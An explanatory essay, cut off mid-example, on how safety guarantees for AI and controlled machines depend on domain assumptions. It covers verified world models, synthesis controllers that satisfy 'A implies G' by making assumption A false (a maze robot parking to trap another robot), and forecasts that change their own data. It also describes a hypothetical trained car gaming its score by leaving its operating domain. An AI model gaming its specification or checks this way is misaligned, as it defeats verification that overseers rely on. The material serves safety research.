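# When an AI system or an adversary pushes conditions outside the domain of a safety guarantee

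## What does a safety guarantee assume about its surroundings?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, backed by a proof or a calculated bound, that the system will meet a defined standard of acceptable behaviour. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must support such claims before regulators will certify their products, and some researchers want the same for AI systems that drive vehicles, manage infrastructure or act with little supervision. A guarantee always depends on conditions. For example, certifying a bridge for forty-tonne lorries does not guarantee that it can carry sixty-tonne ones.

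The conditions that a safety guarantee assumes are hard to keep fixed for an AI system, because the system affects its surroundings. Pedestrians learn how an automated car behaves and cross the road differently. Borrowers who know how a credit model scores applications change what they write on them. An attacker can look for conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover and then create them. Economists, criminologists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have each worked on part of this problem, mostly separately.

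### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for AI safety guarantees. It starts from the limits of testing. Testers may miss faults, and users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Under the framework, a guaranteed-safe system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world outside it, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

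An appendix to their paper defines this formally. A policy π, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), for instance the probability that π injures nobody in the world that m describes. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in the permitted range. Both inputs to ψ are mathematical objects, and neither is the actual world.

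Suppose engineers prove that an automated car never hits a pedestrian, provided the road is dry, the car's sensors are accurate and pedestrians move within stated bounds, say no faster than three metres a second. Their world model contains equations for the car's motion and brakes, its sensor error and everything a pedestrian might do within those bounds. The specification rules out contact between car and pedestrian. The verifier checks every course of events the world model allows and finds no contact.

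If engineers prove that a car will stop in time on dry roads and the road then freezes, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the frozen road. The car may still stop in time because it happens to be going slowly, or it may not, and neither outcome would refute the proof.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the point as a formula for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control. Let Ĝ be a guarantee about a model m and the design-time data x. Let G be the corresponding property of the real machine w in its real environment e, and let A be the assumptions that connect the two. Then:

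(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (A holds for w, e, m, x) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G)

When A is false the implication still holds, as any implication with a false premise does, and G can be true or false.

### Operating domain and domain conditions

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions that its makers intend it for and that its guarantee covers. Each of these is a domain condition, such as a dry road, a sensor error below some threshold, or a pedestrian's top speed. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain". The usual definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI systems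 in general, including multi-modal models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a claim limited in this way, that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) wrote *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* for people who must argue that a real product is safe. They note that safety is "no longer assured" when a vehicle operates outside its domain, and they ask its makers to argue separately that it is safe inside the domain and that it remains safe enough outside. If the domain is dry roads, for example, a proof that the vehicle is safe on them supports only the first argument.

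A domain description needs enough detail to capture differences that affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues describe a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area whose domain description lists "people". This entry is too coarse because children and adults behave differently enough to affect safety. An entry for walls can be too coarse for an office robot, since a laser scanner may miss a translucent one. If the car's engineers write "pedestrians present" and derive their bound on pedestrian speed from observations of adults, a running child can exceed it on a street that matches every other entry in the description.

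Published guarantees state far more assumptions about their mathematical models than about sensing, people or faults. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance that appeared between 2014 and 2024. They left out unfalsifiable statements, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". Of the labels they attached to the rest, 54 per cent concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception, although a machine usually has to detect an obstacle to avoid it. Assumptions about human behaviour, and about faults or tampering, each came to less than 6 per cent. These two figures deserve less weight than the one for sensing, because the survey excluded research on security and human-machine interaction, where those two kinds of assumption would mostly appear.

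### Who can move a condition

Li and colleagues group assumptions by subject: physics, modelling, sensing and outside constraints. When a guarantee's surroundings may change, it matters more who can make a condition false, so the table sorts the car's domain conditions that way. It adds a top speed, since any proof about braking also has to assume one.

| Domain condition | Who can move it | How it might fail |
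|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below the limit in the proof | The car controls it | The planning software accelerates to make up time |
| Pedestrians move within stated bounds | The car influences it | People learn that the car always yields and step out closer to it |
| The road is dry | Nobody; the car does not affect it | Rain freezes overnight |
| The sensors are accurate | An adversary can set it | Someone feeds a sensor false signals |

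The engineers can enforce the speed condition with a limiter that overrides the planning software. Hawkins and colleagues note that a submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth can rise again, but a car in extreme weather cannot restore its permitted conditions in this way and needs another way to keep the risk low. Vehicles can also avoid some conditions by choosing a different route. An autonomous ship whose domain requires a minimum channel width may take a route with wider channels, and a car may avoid a bridge that tends to ice over, though a flash flood can leave no time to reroute.

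The sorting also affects what counts as evidence. The car does not change how often ice forms, so weather records from past winters remain a fair guide to how often the guarantee will lapse. Records of pedestrians from before the car's launch may be a poorer guide, because those people had never encountered it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. One may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles in the same operating domain. (At the customary 95 per cent confidence, the limit would be about three failures per million miles.) But if human drivers become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they are used to them, the conclusion may no longer hold. Past frequencies are even less useful against an adversary, because the attacker picks the time and place, so engineers have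 to ask what the worst possible signal would do.

Some conditions belong in more than one row. For example, fog, mud or an attacker can each interfere with a sensor. Scale also matters, because one car on a test permit will hardly change how pedestrians in a city cross the road, but ten thousand cars might.

### Shift as the normal case

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that distributional shift, a difference between the data at design time and the data in use, will occur. They add that the assumptions in a world model may hold only part of the time. The model's domain of applicability and the uncertainty about its different pieces must therefore be represented and taken into account, and people should be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs. A runtime monitor would check during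 operation whether the assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system when they fail.

Their definition of a guaranteed-safe system goes further, in that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible should err on the side of including too much. Read strictly, this means modelling how pedestrians react to the car instead of assuming it. The formalism allows this, since the next state depends on the system's action, but the modellers must then include pedestrians' habits in the state. A model that tracks only positions and speeds cannot represent pedestrians in a neighbourhood becoming bolder.

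Nobody has a precise model of such habits, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest a nondeterministic model instead, which specifies a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities if necessary. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set, so the result depends heavily on how wide the set is. If it includes a pedestrian who leaps from behind a parked van one metre ahead of the bumper, no moving car can pass verification. If it excludes that pedestrian, the guarantee again relies on a domain condition, which the car's own behaviour may gradually make false. The engineers could also write the domain into the specification, so that leaving it counts as a violation, but they would still need a model of what causes the car to leave it.

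### The price of a model that may be wrong

One objection to the programme is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit, and that the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account. In their example, if a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

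If the model is right at all n steps, the proof applies. The probability of that is a product of n factors, each at least 1 − ε. The steps need not be independent, provided that ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. If ε bounds only the unconditional error rate at each step, the slightly weaker bound 1 − nε holds. Both are lower bounds on the probability of staying safe, since the car may well stay safe even when its model is wrong.

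For a car whose model makes ten predictions a second, the floor looks like this:

| Error rate ε per step | One minute (600 steps) | One hour (36,000 steps) | 100 hours (3.6 million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.2% | 2.7% | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.4% | 69.8% | about 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.94% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.6% | 69.8% |

Even a very good model therefore supports a strong guarantee only for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, for a related reason, deploying systems for finite periods and verifying them again before each renewal.

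The error rate ε is harder to establish, because it must describe the n steps that the car will actually go through, in the situations that its own driving creates. Suppose engineers measure ε on recordings of human test drivers and find one error in a million steps. The few cases the model gets wrong include a pedestrian who walks out on purpose, confident that the vehicle will stop. People rarely do that to a human driver. If they do it to the automated car so often that the model fails once in 10,000 steps, the floor for an hour's driving drops from 96.5 to 2.7 per cent, with no change to the model or the proof. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

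*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound when a program that learns to copy an expert leaves the situations the expert encountered. If the program errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps of its own can grow as T²ε, because one early mistake may carry it into situations the expert never met, where it keeps making mistakes until the end. If ε holds in the situations that the program itself brings about, the expected number is at most Tε. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, T²ε is ten mistakes and Tε is a tenth of one. These theorems concern errors of imitation and do not transfer directly to world models, but the mechanism is the same.

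An old measurement keeps some value if the new behaviour stays close to the old. If the car enters no situation more than c times as often as the test drivers did, its error rate is at most cε. If it enters a situation they never entered, no finite c meets this condition. *Deep SPI* (2025) gives a similar bound on the gap between a policy's performance in the world model and in the real environment. The old data suffice as long as the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's stays below 1/γ for every action, where γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the weight of each successive step. At γ = 0.99, the new policy may make an action only about one per cent more likely than before.

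In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026), the model error depends explicitly on the policy's behavior. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that a controller trained on a simplified model breaks its safety constraints in the full system over a finite period, and the bound loosens as the controller changes its commands more abruptly. The controller's designers can compensate by tightening the constraint in the simplified model. The car's engineers have no such formula for pedestrians. They would have to measure ε on streets where the car is driving, and measure it again as people get used to the car.

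## Can a system meet its specification by breaking its own assumptions?

Reactive synthesis is a method for automatically building controllers that keep responding to inputs, as a lift does. Engineers write down what they expect of the surroundings (the assumptions, A) and what the controller must achieve (the guarantees, G). A software tool then searches for a controller that satisfies "if A holds, then G holds", written A ⇒ G. The tool treats the task as a game on a graph whose points are situations, with the controller and its surroundings taking turns to move. It looks for a strategy, or policy, that satisfies A ⇒ G whatever moves the surroundings make.

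Synthesis tools regularly return controllers that satisfy a specification A ⇒ G by making the assumption A false, because the formula is their only information about what the engineers want.

### Why a broken assumption counts as success

| Assumption A | Guarantee G | A ⇒ G | A ∧ G ("A and G") |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | met | met |
| holds | fails | not met | not met |
| fails | holds | met | not met |
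| fails | fails | met | not met |

In the last row, A and G are both false, so the controller satisfies A ⇒ G without achieving G. If the controller can influence A, it can make A false itself, and the tool will accept the result. A controller that does this follows an assumption-breaking strategy.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

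Their technical example is a controller that answers requests. Write r for "a request arrives" and g for "the controller grants it". The symbol □ means "at every step", ◇ "now or at some later step", ○ "at the next step", and ¬r W g "no request until there is a grant". The specification is:

(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) ⇒ □(r → ○g)

The specification assumes that requests never stop permanently and that, after each request, no other arrives until the controller has granted one. It guarantees that the controller grants every request at the next step.

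A useless controller that never grants anything satisfies the specification just as fully as one that grants every request on time, because A is false in every possible run. If a request arrives at step 5, any later request comes before a grant and breaks the rule against repeated requests. If no later request arrives, requests have stopped for good, which breaks the other assumption. That assumption also fails if no request ever arrives.

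### The robot that parks in the way

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which a synthesis tool produces a strategy that meets its specification by breaking its own assumptions. The example is a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so robots can move between the rows only through the middle column. A robot starts in the lower right cell and must keep visiting both the upper left and lower right cells. A second robot, which the tool treats as a moving obstacle, starts in the lower left cell. In each round the obstacle moves by at most one cell, then the robot does, and neither can enter an occupied cell.

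If the obstacle could do anything at all, it could stop in the middle column for ever and no strategy would work. The engineers therefore assume that it visits the lower left and upper right cells again and again, which means that it must keep clearing the passage. Under this assumption the robot can do its job as follows:

1. It waits in the lower right until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
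2. It moves to the lower middle cell and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. It moves to the upper middle cell and from there to its goal in the upper left.
4. It returns in the same way once the obstacle has gone back down.

Majumdar and colleagues ran the problem through slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, and got a different strategy. The robot waits until the obstacle has gone up, then moves into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that cell again, so the assumption is false and the specification is met, even though the robot never goes to the upper left. If the obstacle doesn't move immediately, the robot stays in the middle passage and traps it.

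The same thing happened in all five versions of this maze tested, up to 63 columns wide or 20 rows high. The blocking strategies were also much smaller than the cooperative ones, with 10 internal states against 46 in the smallest maze and 397 against 14,259 in the widest. Blocking occurs because the standard algorithm can give the same rank to a situation where the controller can force its way to its goal and one where it can only keep the surroundings from reaching theirs. A strategy that follows the ranks therefore doesn't distinguish between the two.

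The fault also occurs outside toy mazes. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications and found that it is a common problem for a controller to be able to force its surroundings to violate the assumptions. Their tool also finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem, so that engineers can rewrite them.

### What a better controller would do

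Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should meet four goals. The implication A ⇒ G expresses only the first, "Be Correct!", which means achieving G whenever A holds. "Don't be Lazy!" means achieving as much of G as possible even after A has failed. In their example, engineers design a flight control system for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When too many arrive, A is false, and a controller that merely satisfies the implication may stop serving any of them. "Never Give Up!" means still trying to achieve G when the controller can't force success against the worst possible environment but might succeed against the actual one. "Cooperate!" means letting the environment fulfil A, or helping it to.

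For the last goal, they rank the rows of the table differently. A row scores 1 if both A and G hold, 0.75 if only G holds, 0.25 if only A holds, and 0 if neither holds. The numbers only illustrate an order, but the row where neither holds, in which the robot parks forever, drops from 1 to 0. None of the eleven approaches they compared met all four goals.

GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted class of specifications that tools can solve fairly fast, and its rules provide a partial remedy. GR(1) distinguishes safety conditions, which fail at a definite moment ("no second request before a grant"), from liveness conditions, which require that something keeps happening and which no finite record can refute. A controller must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as its surroundings keep their safety assumptions. The controller that never grants now fails, because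 it misses its one-step deadline before any assumption has failed. But Bloem and colleagues show that a controller can again succeed by breaking the assumptions if the guarantee is weakened from "grant at the next step" to "grant eventually". It can then withhold grants without missing a deadline, and the assumptions fail as before. The assumption and the guarantee in the maze example are also liveness conditions, and the GR(1) rules did not stop the robot from parking.

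A stronger requirement is that the controller be assumption-preserving, meaning that it never prevents the surroundings from fulfilling A. Engineers can ensure this in advance by checking that the surroundings can achieve A whatever the controller does, which amounts to running the synthesis with the roles swapped. Bloem and colleagues call this check "rather strong", and the maze fails it because a robot can always block the passage, even though the maze has a good cooperative solution.

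### Keeping the assumption possible

Majumdar and colleagues therefore require the strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite stretch of play, the surroundings still have some way to fulfil their liveness assumptions. The parked robot's strategy fails this requirement once the robot settles in the lower left.

A single run can't show whether a strategy is non-conflicting, because the definition concerns what could still have happened. Majumdar and colleagues prove this with a pair of small graphs, and the maze is another example. Suppose the obstacle wanders forever between the upper left and upper middle cells while the robot waits below it. The cooperative robot would have let the obstacle through as soon as it had visited the upper right cell, but another robot might have planned to seal the passage then. Both robots produce the same run, so an inspector with a complete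 log would need the strategy itself to tell which robot made it. For the same reason, engineers can't add the requirement to G as one more condition on runs.

The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues finds a non-conflicting strategy that satisfies A ⇒ G, or shows that none exists. A non-conflicting strategy never prevents the surroundings from meeting the assumptions A. When the algorithm handles sets of situations at once, its running time grows with the square of the number of situations, as the standard method's does. On the mazes it took about ten times as long as the standard method, for example 201 seconds against 21 in the maze with 20 rows. If the surroundings fulfil A whenever they can, the controller achieves both A and G. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also presents a way to synthesise controllers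 that never prevent any assumption from being met, and adds quick tests for faulty specifications.

The weak point is what counts as "possible", since Majumdar and colleagues note that their method assumes a maximally flexible environment. If the obstacle has to recharge its battery in the lower left before it can go on to the upper right, and the model omits the battery, the cooperative robot still blocks it by waiting in the lower middle cell.

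Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* that the fault lies in the assumption. They hold that an assumption should describe strategies the surroundings may follow. A set of runs is a proper assumption only if each run in it comes from a strategy with which the surroundings can keep the assumption true whatever the controller does. "The obstacle visits the lower left again and again" is not proper, since a robot can prevent it. But the obstacle can keep to an assumption such as "the obstacle moves on along its route whenever the next cell is free", even with a robot in its way. Under that assumption, parking would leave A true and G false, so the tool would have to reject a strategy that parks the robot there.

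The same test applies to the automated car's conditions. Pedestrians can keep to a top speed of three metres a second whatever the car does, but they can't ensure that they are never within a metre of it, because it can drive up to them.

### After an assumption fails

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) tries to combine cooperation with the other goals. Its example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can cheat by standing beside a door so that the door can never open, or be lazy and clean nothing once a single door stays shut. Known methods fix each fault separately, but the time bound for combining them directly grows doubly exponentially with the number of assumptions and guarantees.

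Their alternative is to compute a library of strategies beforehand, one for each set of doors that might keep opening. Every strategy leaves all the doors free to open. During operation, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot picks strategies at random with probabilities based on those estimates. In the long run it settles on the best strategy for the doors that actually keep opening, and in their benchmarks it did so within a few hundred steps.

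The proof requires that the set of doors that keep opening does not depend on what the robot does, as long as it blocks none. This may well hold for doors, but the equivalent condition fails for pedestrians who grow bolder around a car that always yields. The car is non-conflicting because it never makes it impossible for them to stay within the assumed bounds, but its behaviour still makes them less likely to do so.

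Other researchers repair the specification or the controller after a violation. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) works with best-effort strategies. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy reaches the goal against all the same environment behaviours and at least one more. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, weaken the assumptions until they fit what happened, and give up as little of G as they can. In one of their examples, an arbiter shares a data bus between two devices, and the violated assumption is that the bus is never locked.

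Two possible repairs preserve every guarantee on paper. One assumes that the bus is locked only while neither device has access, and the other assumes that the bus always becomes free again eventually. If the specification requires the guarantees only when the assumptions hold, an arbiter could avoid having to meet them by granting access while the bus is locked, which falsifies the first assumption. It can't falsify the second, because it doesn't control the lock. A repaired specification therefore needs to be checked, like the original, for assumptions that the system can falsify.

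### Writing the domain into the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy for guaranteed-safe systems whose world models rest on verified physics. They propose that the specification also require that nothing moves the system beyond the domains where the physical theories are known to be accurate. Applied generally, this replaces A ⇒ G with A ∧ G, so breaking A never counts as success, as the table shows.

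A ∧ G has a different defect, in that no controller can meet it unless the controller can ensure A. Synthesis requires a controller to succeed against every behaviour of its environment, so no controller qualifies if even one behaviour makes A false whatever the controller does. A car can't keep a road dry, for example, so if A is "the road is dry", a car on a frozen road violates the specification whether it is moving or parked. Since every policy fails, the specification can't distinguish good driving from bad.

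Using probabilities weakens the result but doesn't remove it. The probability of A and G together can't exceed the probability of A. If the road freezes on 2 per cent of trips, no car can score above 98 per cent on A ∧ G, while a car with a perfect proof for dry roads scores 100 per cent on A ⇒ G. The lower figure is a better guide to a passenger's risk, but no car could meet a requirement of, say, one failure in a million trips on that measure.

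In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann start with a guarantee that no controller can achieve and compute an assumption about the environment that makes it achievable. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may then choose assumptions to make synthesis succeed, whether or not they describe the real environment.

The workable approach is to treat each domain condition according to who can change it. The car controls its own speed, so the speed limit belongs in the guarantee that if the road is dry and the sensors are accurate, the car stays below the limit and hits nobody. Dry roads have to remain an assumption. Pedestrians' behaviour fits neither category well. If it is an assumption, the car can meet its specification by causing pedestrians to violate that assumption. Making it a requirement would let the car satisfy it by any means, including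 frightening people off the street. Engineers can instead restrict the car's own actions, such as how fast it may approach someone at the kerb, but then they need to know which actions change what pedestrians do. For conditions that depend only on the machine's own motion, control engineers have methods for proving that the machine never leaves a region, a property called forward invariance.

### Systems that no synthesis tool built

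Slugs works on a complete graph in which somebody has listed every move the other robot can make. Training a driving policy or a language model instead adjusts parameters according to rewards or examples. The maze results therefore don't show that a trained system will find or prefer assumption-breaking strategies.

The same fault can also affect checks on trained systems, because it lies in the formula, not in the search. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues applies however developers produced the system. If the world model lets the robot block the passage, a verifier that checks A ⇒ G would certify the parked robot whether it came from slugs or from training. If the world model instead treats A as always true, the verifier can't detect the blocking, because in that model the obstacle always gets through.

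Whether training favours breaking A depends on what it rewards. A car that loses points for every collision gains nothing by leaving its operating domain, but if only collisions inside the domain count, it can improve its score by leaving just before a difficult junction. A later check of A ⇒ G would not catch this, because the formula is also satisfied when collisions happen outside the domain.

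## What happens to a predictor's guarantee when its predictions change the data?

Engineers usually base a predictor's guarantee on a test. They measure its error on data kept out of training and infer that its error in use will be about the same. This inference assumes that both sets of data come from the same distribution, so a matching distribution is a domain condition of the guarantee. Publishing the predictions can make that condition false, because people act on them and their actions can change the data. Unlike the robot that parked in the maze, a predictor can break its guarantee's assumption without following a strategy.

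The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Traffic forecasts do this when drivers crowd onto a road that was forecast to be quiet. Crime forecasts do it when they direct police patrols, and recommendations do it when they shape what people like.

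### A forecast that attracts a crowd

Suppose a town publishes a forecast θ, in thousands, of how many people will come to its yearly festival. Without a forecast, 10 thousand come on average. A high forecast makes the festival sound worth visiting, so each thousand in the forecast attracts another ε thousand, and the average attendance is 10 + εθ. (Here ε measures the strength of this effect, not an error rate.)

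Let ε be 0.5. The town's statisticians fit their model to records from before any forecast and predict 10. If attendance varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, a test on the old records shows a mean squared error of 1. Once the town publishes the forecast, average attendance rises to 15, so the forecast is 5 too low on average and the mean squared error is 26. The test result was correct only for attendance without a published forecast.

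The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the newest data. The table shows four rounds of retraining with ε = 0.5 and four with ε = 1.1.

| Round | Forecast (ε = 0.5) | Average attendance | Error | Forecast (ε = 1.1) | Average attendance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 21 | 33.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 33.1 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
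| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 46.4 | 61.1 | 14.6 |

With ε = 0.5, the forecasts approach 20, and a forecast of 20 comes true, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε = 1.1, every new model fits last year's data perfectly and misses this year's by more than the previous model did. The only forecast that would come true is −100, and retraining moves the forecasts away from it. Attendance at a real festival would stop growing when the town was full, but by then the model's error would be very large.

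### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the feedback with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that results when a model with parameters θ is deployed. For the festival, D(θ) is a distribution with mean 10 + εθ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

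PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model produces. Testing for optimality requires letting each alternative produce its own data, rather than comparing them all on the deployed model's data as a stability test does.

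In the festival example, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 20. The two differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, where the forecast also affects how predictable the outcome is. There are two kinds of coin, X = 1 and X = −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so a higher forecast raises the true probability. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

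When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75 per cent heads for the first kind of coin, and 75 per cent of its tosses come up heads. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent, but only 77 per cent come up heads. Its mean squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coins further from fifty-fifty, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are.

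### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The constants are:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, a limit on how far the data move per unit of change in the model. It satisfies W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
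- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value. (In earlier sections γ was a discount factor.)
- β is the smoothness of the loss, an upper limit on how much its slope changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit.

The proof compares what retraining yields after two different deployments, θ and θ′:

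1. The two sets of data differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. The slope of the average loss therefore differs by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
3. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together and multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error (z − θ)², γ and β are both 2, so the festival forecasts converge when ε is below 1. Convergence can still be slow. Starting from 10, the forecast comes within 0.1 of its stable value after 7 rounds if ε = 0.5. If ε = 0.9, the stable value is 100 and it takes 65 rounds, which is 65 years for a yearly festival.

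Once the model is stable, the test data and the data in use come from the same distribution, so the original inference from test to use is valid again. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) relies on the same condition, that the sensitivity times β/γ is below 1, for prediction sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability.

Above the threshold, the theorem does not guarantee convergence, though retraining may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition is needed by constructing cases where retraining fails without it. If the loss is linear in θ, and so has no curvature, retraining can jump between the two ends of the permitted range forever, however small ε is. In another example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable model exists because no forecast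 matches the outcome it produces.

Such jumps occur wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood that a student graduates jumps at the cutoff below which the school steps in to help. They avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. If an algorithm has "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time is hardly worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, then a random draw from the models it produced is stable on average. This holds for any distribution map.

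In the example with the cutoff at ½, one such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. If it starts from 0 and a forecast of exactly ½ counts as low, its forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. The outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0, so the forecasts end up stable on average but wrong by about ½ every time.

### Stability without safety

Stability is easy to check by collecting data under the deployed model, fitting a new model, and seeing whether it does better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because one never finds a reason to change a stable model in the data collected under it. Optimality is hard to certify, because one can't tell from those data how another model would perform once people had reacted to it.

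*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the death is recorded in the data as confirmation of the estimate.

Suppose that 40 per cent of a group of patients die with treatment and 90 per cent die without it, and that doctors withdraw treatment when the forecast risk of death exceeds 50 per cent. A model that forecasts 90 per cent is stable, because the doctors withdraw treatment and 90 per cent of the patients die. A model that forecasts 40 per cent is also stable, because the doctors continue treatment and 40 per cent die. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and retraining on the data from one will never lead to the other. The model that forecasts 90 per cent is performatively optimal because it has the lower mean squared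 error, 0.09 against 0.24, since outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all the patients die. Performative risk measures prediction error, so developers who want fewer deaths have to include deaths in the loss or in a separate safety specification.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that use a model to identify patients likely to need readmission and give them extra care. If the care works, fewer of them return, and retraining on those results lowers the risk estimates for similar patients, who may then not get the care.

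Perdomo and colleagues prove that the parameters of a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2L_zε/γ apart, where L_z is the greatest rate at which the loss changes as the data change. In the coin example the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.08. The bound is useful when the feedback is weak but may exclude little when it is strong. Fybish and Susnjak note that a stable model can then even have the highest performative risk of any model. The bound doesn't apply to the mortality model, because its distribution map jumps at the doctors' cutoff and so has no finite ε.

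### From forecasts to actions

A forecast changes the world through the people who use it, while a car or a trading program acts directly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and reward. The rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are ordinarily fixed, but here both depend on the deployed policy π and are written r_π and P_π. One of the paper's motivating examples is an automated vehicle to which pedestrians and other drivers adapt.

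A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment that it produces. Mandal and colleagues use an example with a single state and two actions to show that such a policy may not give the best result available. If the system chooses action a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and b gives ½ + εθ. Action a gives less reward than b, but choosing it more often raises the reward of b.

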